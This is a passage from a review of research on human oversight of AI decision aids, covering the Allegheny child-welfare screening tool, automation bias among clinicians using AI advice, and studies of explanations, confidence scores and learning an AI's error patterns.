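Screeners could compensate for this particular fault because it affected families whose records they could read. A false zero changes nothing for a family with no records. Fogliato and colleagues confirmed that the errors were not random. Reports with understated scores were more likely to be screened in than correctly scored reports with the same recalculated score, and more likely to lead to services, which suggests that these families were at higher risk than even the corrected score indicated. Staff might have done worse if the files had not revealed the errors, or if the county had shown them only the score to save time.

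The study cannot separate these influences because it examines past decisions. Nobody randomly gave some screeners wrong scores or withheld the files from others, which would have been unethical with real children. The study provides good evidence that staff did not follow the scores blindly, but its explanations of why are only informed guesses.

Interviews at the same office support the guess about independent information. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed or interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors about five years after the tool's launch. In one case, staff overruled a high score that seemed to come from a father's record because they knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they screened in a report with a low score because the caller had described a worrying relative who was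 visiting, and the tool had no data on the visit. They also discounted strings of reports that separated parents made against each other during a custody dispute.

Four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool, so this kind of reasoning doesn't seem to depend entirely on experience from before 2016. But Kawakami and colleagues did not measure how often the reasoning led to the right answer. The office was also using a later version of the tool by the time of their study.

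### What they did not know about the tool

The same staff knew little about how the tool produced its scores. One screener asked the interviewer to explain it, and another wondered whether dead relatives could affect the result. The county had published detailed documentation for outsiders but told its own staff little because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

So the screeners experimented. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, and ran it with and without a particular family member to see what changed. The ideas they formed about what the tool did and when it failed were partly right. They correctly believed that repeated reports and younger children raised the score. Many also thought that every additional person raised it, but a larger number of children lowered it. One screener was sure that the allegations made no difference, then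 added new ones to a report and saw the score go up.

Poor knowledge of the tool limits what an overseer can do about a fault. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change to the inputs. Someone who knew the inputs could have checked them and reported a specific problem, but staff who found the tool erratic mostly trusted it less. The screeners' good decisions in 2016 and 2017 protected individual children but did not get the faulty queries fixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the files.

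Staff also did not always act on what they knew. Kawakami and colleagues heard about monthly meetings at which analysts discussed how often the office had overruled the flags. Nobody knew of an official limit, but some workers said they had followed a high score against their own judgement so that no one could accuse them of ignoring the tool. Workers also had to write an explanation when they overruled a flag, and several had stopped sending feedback because they only received explanations of why the score was right. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites the study of the fault as evidence that its staff do not rely too heavily on the tool, but that study covers only the first 17 months, before these habits had time to form.

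### Whether disagreement led to better decisions

A screener can disagree with a wrong score and still make a bad decision. The best evidence that these disagreements were sound is what happened after the investigations. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families. The caseworkers who investigate do not see the score, so they were not merely agreeing with it, but they work for the same agency as the screeners and may share their assumptions. Nobody investigated the reports that staff screened out, so this comparison cannot detect a child whom they wrongly left at home.

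Racial and economic disparities are another test. Fogliato and colleagues compared the percentage of reports that staff screened in before and after the launch with what the tool would have done alone, had it investigated the same total number of reports in order of score:

| Reports involving | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Black child | 68 | 62 | 66 |
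| No Black child | 59 | 53 | 51 |
| A child in a poorer neighbourhood | 66 | 58 | 65 |
| No child in a poorer neighbourhood | 61 | 57 | 54 |

Staff using the tool had a racial gap of 9 percentage points, compared with 15 for the tool alone. This comparison uses the scores the tool displayed, so the 15-point gap reflects its fault. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) also found that workers narrowed the gap. In a post about that study, GroupLens (2022), a research group at the University of Minnesota, describes a worker who disregarded a prison sentence from ten years earlier because it had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

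Staff may well have been right to discount old convictions, but a smaller gap does not prove it, because deciding every report by coin toss would also leave almost no gap. Checking whether they were right would require knowing how the children fared.

The table also shows that the racial gap was 9 points before the tool was introduced, so on these figures the tool neither narrowed nor widened it. Later work is more favourable. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found that the tool reduced the gaps between Black and White children in both screening and removal from home, and their analysis of false positives and false negatives suggests that both groups benefited. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool, so some caution is reasonable. A Stanford University evaluation, which the county summarises in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening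 Tool* (2023), estimated that the gap in investigations shrank by about a third, but the change was not statistically significant. However, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502* records a 2023 American Civil Liberties Union analysis that criticised the tool for higher screen-in rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because staff may discriminate less with the tool than they did without it, and also less than the tool would by itself. Neither comparison shows whether a particular override was correct.

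### The tool since then

The county fixed the faulty queries and kept the tool. It introduced a second version in December 2018, and later versions predict only removal from home. According to the Department of Human Services, the county stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Screeners had made much the same complaint about feuding parents.

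By April 2024 the tool also had more influence on the decision. For a score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16, the screener now saw a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the number, and the software set the decision to screen in by default. For a score of 12 or less where every child was at least seven, it set the default to screen out. Supervisors could change either default and regularly did. The default to screen out deserves particular attention because the 2016 fault mainly produced scores that were too low. Staff caught those errors by reading the files, and a default gives them less reason to do so. The department also planned a training module on how the tool works and individual feedback on overrides, which would address much of what the interviewed workers said they lacked.

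The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as in use and as a support for professional judgement. According to the page, the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal. A screener who took the page literally would misread every score.

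## Clinicians working with AI advice that is sometimes wrong

Medical researchers give clinicians old scans or invented patients, add AI advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and compare the answers. Because no patient's care depends on the result, they can deliberately give wrong advice, which would be unethical with child-welfare screeners, and can also ask the same clinicians to work without the AI.

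### The mammography experiment of 2023

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images and helping doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

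Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 80 percent of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81 and 25 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82 and 46 percent for very experienced ones. The three groups performed almost equally well with correct advice, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not learn that its very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as its inexperienced ones to resist a bad suggestion.

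The study included only five very experienced radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. A bigger problem is that nobody read the mammograms without advice. Some would have chosen the wrong category anyway, so the 60-point gap for the inexperienced group combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from correct advice.

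### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Researchers in Beijing avoided this problem with a randomised crossover design, in which every participant works both with and without the AI. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 knee MRI scans and judged whether a ligament had ruptured. Some began with the AI and some without it, then they swapped two weeks later and read the same scans again. The AI by itself got about 9 percent of the scans wrong, and the researchers planted no additional errors.

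The clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2 percent without the AI to 96.4 percent with it. The AI alone was about 91 percent accurate, so the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone. That was not the case in the face-matching and heart-recording experiments described earlier.

Yet the researchers also attributed 45.5 percent of the errors that clinicians made with the AI to automation bias. They got this figure by sorting all 8,000 readings according to who was right. The table gives percentages of all readings:

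| | Right both times | Right only with AI | Right only without AI | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 79.9 | 10.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| AI wrong | 5.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The clinicians made 290 errors while using the AI. In 132 of these (45.5 percent), the AI was wrong and the same clinician had read the same scan correctly without it. The researchers called these errors automation bias.

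This is a large share of a small number. Without the AI, the clinicians made roughly 1,000 errors, and the AI's correct advice fixed 833 of them. The definition also attributes to the AI every change from right to wrong on a scan it misread, although people who read 200 scans twice would change some answers anyway. On the same scans, about 60 readings changed from wrong to right despite the AI's bad advice, so the net loss was around 70 correct readings.

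The table also lets us calculate accuracy with and without advice on the same scans. Accuracy rose from about 88 to 99 percent where the AI was right and fell from about 77 to 67 percent where it was wrong. That fall is much smaller than the comparison by Dratsch and colleagues might suggest. The clinicians could also see a confidence rating and the patient's medical history, which may have helped them reject bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that found the same pattern. Correct advice helped a great deal, and incorrect advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

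The researchers estimated that withholding the AI's answer on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead would prevent 55 of the 132 misleading events, but reduce total errors only from 290 to 265. Some of the clinicians' unaided answers on those scans would also have been wrong.

### Wrong advice from language models

Diagnosing a patient from a written history gives a doctor more freedom in how to reason than reading a scan does, and an AI can offer a whole argument as well as a label. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this kind of diagnosis in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of consulting recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the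 recommendations for three of the six cases.

Assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent and those with partly flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, though the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the advice on the other three helped both groups equally, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants did so, which would further reduce the measured effect.

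Like the mammography experiment, this trial had no group without AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides that comparison. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were difficult to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but in a randomly chosen set the doctor could not see them. The researchers did not alter the suggestions.

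When a suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56 percent of the time. When it was wrong and hidden, the doctor's diagnosis still matched it 39 percent of the time. Much of what looks like deference in other experiments may therefore be coincidence, because a misleading set of symptoms can mislead the doctor and the AI in the same way. The remaining gap of 17 points might be due to chance, since the trial was small. Across all consultations, the share in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis among up to three rose from 62 to 75 percent with the AI. (One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without it could not look anything up, which probably flatters the result.)

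### Cancers that the AI missed

A clinician can disagree with a wrong suggestion, but when an AI tool misses a cancer, it displays nothing, and the clinician has to find the cancer without a prompt. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers judged 60 mammograms without help and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI tool. The researchers had selected for mammograms on which the tool made genuine errors. It had missed a cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14, so it was wrong in 47 percent of the set.

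For cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without the tool to 39 percent with it. This is worrying because the readers were experienced and could find most of these cancers unaided.

By contrast, readers did better with the tool on the cases with false prompts, correctly clearing 39 percent of them with it and 21 percent without it, even though it had marked something as suspicious. Simple obedience to the AI can't explain both results. Greater reluctance to call women back in the second round could explain both, and the design cannot rule this out because everyone did the unaided round first. The lack of prompts on the missed cancers and the low suspicion scores on the false prompts could also have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with a false prompt,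 on which the tool's highest score was 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the tool, and two did with it.

Eye tracking showed that readers searched slightly less on the missed cancers when they used the tool, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane attributes the fall in detection to this reduced searching. But a 6 percent drop in fixations seems too small to account for most of it. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided that it was nothing. In another eye-tracking experiment, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms that the researchers had not selected for AI errors. With AI support, the radiologists spent more time on real lesions and were more accurate overall, according to RSNA's *AI Spots More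 Lesions on Mammograms*. AI support may therefore draw attention toward the lesions it detects and away from those it misses.

### Novices and experts

Experts resist wrong advice better than novices in most of these experiments. The clearest example is *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulging spots in blood vessels of the brain. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23 percent with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60 to 47 percent, and very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. The contrast between novices and experts is large, but each group made only 30 readings per condition, too few to conclude that the AI had no effect on experts.

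In the knee experiment, experts again lost the fewest correct answers to bad advice. They also had the least to gain from good advice:

| Clinicians | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy with AI (%) | Errors corrected, per person | Correct answers lost, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports medicine experts | 96.5 | 98.2 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Sports medicine trainees | 89.8 | 96.2 | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| Other orthopaedic clinicians | 79.0 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 4.5 |

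The third group lost nearly three times as many correct answers as the experts, but the AI fixed eight errors for each correct answer the group lost, compared with about three for the experts. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* also observes that the gains and risks are both concentrated among junior readers. A hospital that withheld AI from novices because they are easily misled would deny it to the people it helps most.

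The third group had five to ten years of experience in general orthopaedics, the same as the experts had in sports medicine, but lacked systematic training in this type of injury. Years in the profession are therefore a poor measure of how well someone knows a particular task.

Expertise seems to protect people better against a false finding than against a missing one. The experts in the aneurysm experiment could look at the marked vessel and recognise a normal variation. The screening readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues were also experienced and were not misled by the false prompts, but they missed many cancers that had no prompt. Knowing what a cancer looks like helps only if the expert looks at the right spot and takes it seriously. This comparison is tentative because the tasks differed and the groups were small, and because the five very experienced radiologists tested by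 Dratsch and colleagues still got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong.

### Knowing that the tool makes mistakes

Before the knee experiment, the researchers told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it when its confidence was low. Yet the cases in which the AI misled them clustered where its displayed confidence was lowest. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, and one called its mistakes obvious.

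The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Neither experiment included an untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly was not enough. A physician can know that a language model makes mistakes and still not recognize that its advice about a particular patient is wrong.

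Qazi and colleagues have since tested the effect of warning physicians about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 trained physicians worked on six cases, three of them with deliberately flawed advice from a newer model. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a rating of each recommendation, derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The design cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of information, though physicians could use only the ratings to judge which three cases to distrust. Other AI systems did part of the checking, so the physicians did not become better at finding errors by themselves.

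### Reading the case first

Pesapane advises young radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI output, and calls this the easiest way to avoid anchoring on someone else's answer. An experiment that Pesapane led offers little support for this, though the advice is sensible and the Allegheny screeners show how useful independent information can be.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI advice. The researchers had secretly shifted the advice by one category in 30 percent of cases. In half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the advice first and followed it in 36.1 percent of readings. In the other half, they gave an initial answer before seeing the advice, then switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9 percent of readings. Each condition had 180 readings,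 so the true benefit of answering first could be anywhere from none to about 12 percentage points.

The two percentages are also not quite comparable, because the first includes readings in which the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone, while the second counts only correct answers that the radiologist gave up. A fairer comparison would probably be less favorable to reading first.

A first reading protects the patient only if the radiologist keeps to it when the AI disagrees. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had changed an answer after seeing AI output. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is a good reason. About as many said they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust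 in the AI, so they had learned nothing new about the image.

Reading first has another benefit, which these experiments do not measure. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line whenever they disagree with the AI, so that after a year the department has a record of where the tool fails on the department's own patients. Radiologists who see the AI's answer before forming their own have fewer disagreements to record.

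### Planted errors and natural errors

AI assistance has done well in large trials where nobody tampered with the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. The review reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with 44 percent less reading work. Cancers that caused symptoms before the next screening were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be chance, but the rate should have been higher with AI if relying on the tool had made radiologists miss many cancers.

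The benefit is less consistent for open-ended reasoning. In a randomised trial that the review also covers, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while the model alone scored 92 percent. Those physicians would have gained from following the AI more often, a possibility that discussions of automation bias can obscure.

Most of these results are compatible with the alarming ones because the overall effect of AI advice depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy by 60 points, as it did for the inexperienced radiologists in 2023. Overall accuracy then falls by 18 points if 30 percent of the advice is wrong, but by only 3 if 5 percent is wrong, and the benefit of the correct advice can easily outweigh that smaller loss. In the knee experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by about 11 points and wrong advice lowered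 it by about 10. If clinicians behaved the same way at other error rates, the AI would have to be wrong on more than half of the scans to do more harm than good.

Planted errors therefore exaggerate the total harm. They may also differ in kind from natural errors, because an AI tends to fail on difficult cases, where the clinician may fail too, while a researcher can attach a wrong label to an easy case. A high rate of disease in the test set may also change how people decide. Forty of the 60 women in the experiment by Taib and colleagues had cancer, while a screening programme finds it in perhaps six in 1,000. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a higher proportion of cancers can shift a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist noticing.

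However, face-matching research found that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Clinicians may well accept a larger share of wrong suggestions in a hospital than in the laboratory, where wrong suggestions are more common, even though this affects far fewer patients.

Averages from natural conditions also don't show which patients the errors affect. In MASAI, some women in the AI group whose cancers surfaced later may have had cancers that a radiologist would have found without the tool. The trial cannot identify these women because each mammogram was read in only one way. If a tool's misses were concentrated in one type of patient, those patients could be worse off even as the overall detection rate rose. Detecting this would require an experiment that compares the same cases with and without the AI and separates out the cases the AI got wrong.

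Evidence from ordinary clinical work is still limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assistance from those of doctors who did not. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. The comparison provides little evidence about error detection, because it did not isolate the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

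### Loss of skill

All of these experiments tested clinicians at one point in time, and most of the participants had trained without AI. Their ability to reject a wrong suggestion depends on a skill that long use of the AI might weaken, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers a study of examinations that doctors carried out without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the software came into routine use and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain some of the drop.

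Doctors may still find more adenomas with the software than they ever did alone. In a separate randomised trial, it raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. The lost skill would matter when the software fails to mark a growth, because then only the doctor can find it. A rising overall detection rate could hide the loss of skill for years unless the hospital also measured how its doctors perform without the software.

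## Whether explanations, confidence scores and training help overseers find errors

Many clinicians in these experiments knew that the AI made mistakes, but they could not tell when it was wrong about the patient in front of them. Researchers have tried to help by giving people more information about the AI, but disagree about which information people need.

### Three views of what overseers need to know

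One view is that overseers need to know why a system gave its output. For example, a radiologist can discount a tool's diagnosis of lung cancer if she can see that the tool relied on a part of the image outside the lung. The hope of making such checks possible has driven much of the research on explainable AI, which tries to help people understand how AI systems work. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) argues that people find it hard to validate a prediction when they cannot see how the AI arrived at it.

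Another view is that overseers need to know when the system tends to fail. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it misjudges snowy scenes, and they don't need to know how the camera calculates exposure to do this. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They argue that people need an accurate mental model of where this boundary lies.

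*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023; also the source of the lung and camera examples) argues that people need an easy way to check an AI's output. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Someone who hears only "yes" has to trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws its path, they can check whether the line crosses a wall. This check works whether or not the drawing reflects how the AI found the answer.

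### Explanations that made people agree

Early experiments seemed to favour explanations, because people who saw them made better decisions than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI alone 87 percent, and people assisted by the AI 75 percent. With the AI so far ahead, an explanation would have raised people's scores even if it only made them follow the AI's advice.

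Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. In the review tasks, each participant judged 50 reviews, 8 of which the AI got wrong. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced the answer.

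On the beer reviews, people alone were 82 percent accurate and the AI alone was 84 percent accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent. Those who also saw highlighting that explained the AI's answer reached 88 percent, so the explanations did not measurably improve accuracy.

Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. In signal detection theory, this looks like a change in the response criterion, with little or no gain in sensitivity. Overall accuracy can hide such a change. If the AI gives 42 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, a gain of 2 percentage points in people's accuracy on the correct answers roughly cancels a loss of 10 points on the wrong ones.

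Better explanations may not solve this problem. The researchers wrote the explanations for the law school questions themselves, with the help of a test-preparation book. When people saw an argument for the AI's answer, they still did worse on the questions it got wrong.

The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation did about 5 percent better than those who saw only its confidence. The reviews that the AI misjudged were easy for most people, so participants may have noticed some obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

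People's opinions are a poor guide to which explanations work. On the beer reviews, participants who saw explanations written by a researcher were no more accurate than those who saw only confidence scores, yet 70 percent of them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of the other group.

Explanations can also do harm when the AI's answer is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people in which wrong explanations given with correct advice led people to adopt flawed ways of reasoning and keep using them after the AI's help ended. A radiologist who learned to read scans from such explanations could become worse at finding the tool's later mistakes.

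### A transparent model and an apartment with three bathrooms

The highlighted words in the review tasks only approximated the AI's reasoning. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the case most favourable to transparency, in which people could see the entire model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some saw how much the formula added for each square foot, bathroom and so on, while others saw only the price it produced. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but everyone saw the same apartments, and with one exception the formulas gave the same prices.

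The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. It therefore greatly overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the researchers had invented to see who would correct the mistake.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-part formula predicted the model's output most accurately. But people who saw either formula corrected the three-bathroom price less than people who saw only the price. A second experiment with lower, more typical American prices gave the same result.

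This differs from the persuasion that Bansal, Wu and colleagues found. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-part formula followed the model no more closely than people whose eight-part formula was hidden. The groups clearly differed when the model made a mistake, which suggests that transparency made people less able to detect it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In their fourth experiment, they told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. But the warning appeared only on apartments the model had overpriced, so the experiment cannot show whether it would also have led people to change a good price for an unusual apartment.

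The researchers themselves had found the weakness by noticing how much weight the formula gave to bathrooms. Transparency can therefore help someone who has time to audit a model for cases where it will fail, even if it hinders someone judging one case after another. The auditor could then give those judging cases a simple warning.

### Learning when a system fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues used a game to test whether people can learn an error boundary for themselves. Objects moved along a production line, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one defective or not. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern. In one version, it was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Participants could not judge the objects on their own, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

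For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that worked out the correct one. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while the button earned nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is wrong, accepting earns on average

4(1 − p) − 16p = 4 − 20p

cents, so it pays only when p is below 20 percent.

People did learn. One participant began to distrust small red circles after accepting a wrong answer about one, but then accepted wrong answers about small blue circles. Most of this participant's errors came before about the 45th object, when the participant came to distrust small circles of any colour.

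Simple error patterns were easier to learn. Participants did better when Marvin failed only on red squares, for example, than when it failed on both red squares and small circles. They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, because there were more patterns to consider.

Randomness was a greater obstacle. When Marvin erred on 85 percent of the objects in the pattern and on no others, people still learned. When it also erred on 15 percent of the other objects, the share of correct decisions stayed near half. Participants also had less reason to learn in this version, because accepting an answer outside the pattern earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4.

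One system can therefore be easier to oversee than another that is equally accurate. A hospital might reasonably prefer a tool that is slightly less accurate but fails in a way its radiologists can recognise. Learning was easier in the game than it would be in a hospital, though, because participants saw the result after every object. The game also had only 25 participants per version, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying.

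Developers can tell overseers about an AI's weaknesses rather than leave them to discover these themselves. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people short statements of how well an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. The statements helped people identify the AI's failures, which the explanations in the review tasks mostly failed to do. They also helped people rely on the AI more where it was more accurate than they were.

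*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of information also helps people control a changing process. But *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of error affect people's understanding of a system, so the 2019 game remains an important part of the evidence.

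People who oversee AI also ask for this knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use the AI's strengths and weaknesses to decide where to look, and wanted an interface that showed the AI's capabilities and decision process. The workshops did not test whether such an interface would help them find more errors.

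### Updates that break what people have learned

Knowledge of a system's weaknesses can go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by the same research group as the production-line game, describes a doctor who learns over a year that an AI's advice on elderly patients is reliable. An update then makes the AI more accurate overall but worse on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts its advice on these patients and accepts its new mistakes.

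The researchers measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose a head scan tool is right about 900 of 1,000 scans, and its 100 errors all concern patients with earlier brain surgery. The radiologist knows this, checks only those patients and catches 80 percent of the errors. An update fixes 80 of the old errors but introduces 40 new ones in other patients. Its compatibility is 860/900, or about 96 percent. These numbers are hypothetical:

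| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in patients the radiologist checks | 100 | 20 |
| Errors in patients the radiologist trusts the tool on | 0 | 40 |
| Errors the radiologist catches | 80 | 16 |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 44 |

The tool makes 40 fewer errors, but the radiologist misses more than twice as many as before. In experiments with the production-line game, the researchers confirmed that a more accurate but incompatible update can make people and the AI perform worse together. They propose penalizing new versions during training for errors on cases that the old version got right, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility. Developers who know what has changed could also tell overseers.

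### Outputs that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations have had mixed results because they help only when they let people verify the AI's answer. They reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments and judged whether each explanation allowed this. In all five cases where it did, people and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, people did just as well, or appeared to, when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence.

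This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations were checkable after the results were available, and they could easily have judged a borderline case either way. One of their five successes is a trivia-game experiment that Bansal, Wu and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had listed as one in which the AI would have done better alone.

The idea does explain why highlighted text sometimes helps and sometimes misleads. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that fact in a reliable encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the opening praise, but the critic ended up hating the film, the reader has to read to the end to find the error.

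Checkability may also explain the favourable results of Senoner and colleagues. They found that factory workers looking for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looking for lung lesions, did better when a heat map accompanied the AI's verdict. A heat map shows them where to look, and they can then use their own knowledge to decide whether a defect or lesion is there.

With a perfect and effortless check, a person could accept every correct output and redo the rest. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, and the person alone is right in a share h of the cases the AI gets wrong, together they would be right in

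a + (1 − a)h

of all cases. On the beer reviews, with a = 0.84 and h = 0.82, this gives 97 percent, well above the 89 percent that people achieved with confidence scores. The true ceiling is probably lower, because reviews that mislead the AI may also be harder for people.

Many checks can settle only part of a question. If the AI's path crosses a wall, the route is bad, but there may still be another way through the maze. Similarly, a radiologist can inspect a region that a tool has marked, but if the tool marks nothing, there is no particular region to check. This may partly explain why the screening readers Taib and colleagues tested coped better with false prompts than with cancers the tool missed.

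Some outputs, such as the Allegheny County forecasts, cannot be checked easily. Even then, making the inputs easy to verify can be useful, as the screeners' access to the family records suggests.

### What an average over 106 experiments can show

The most widely cited summary of this research, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. The researchers expressed differences in performance in standard deviations so that they could combine results from tasks with different scoring systems.

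People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

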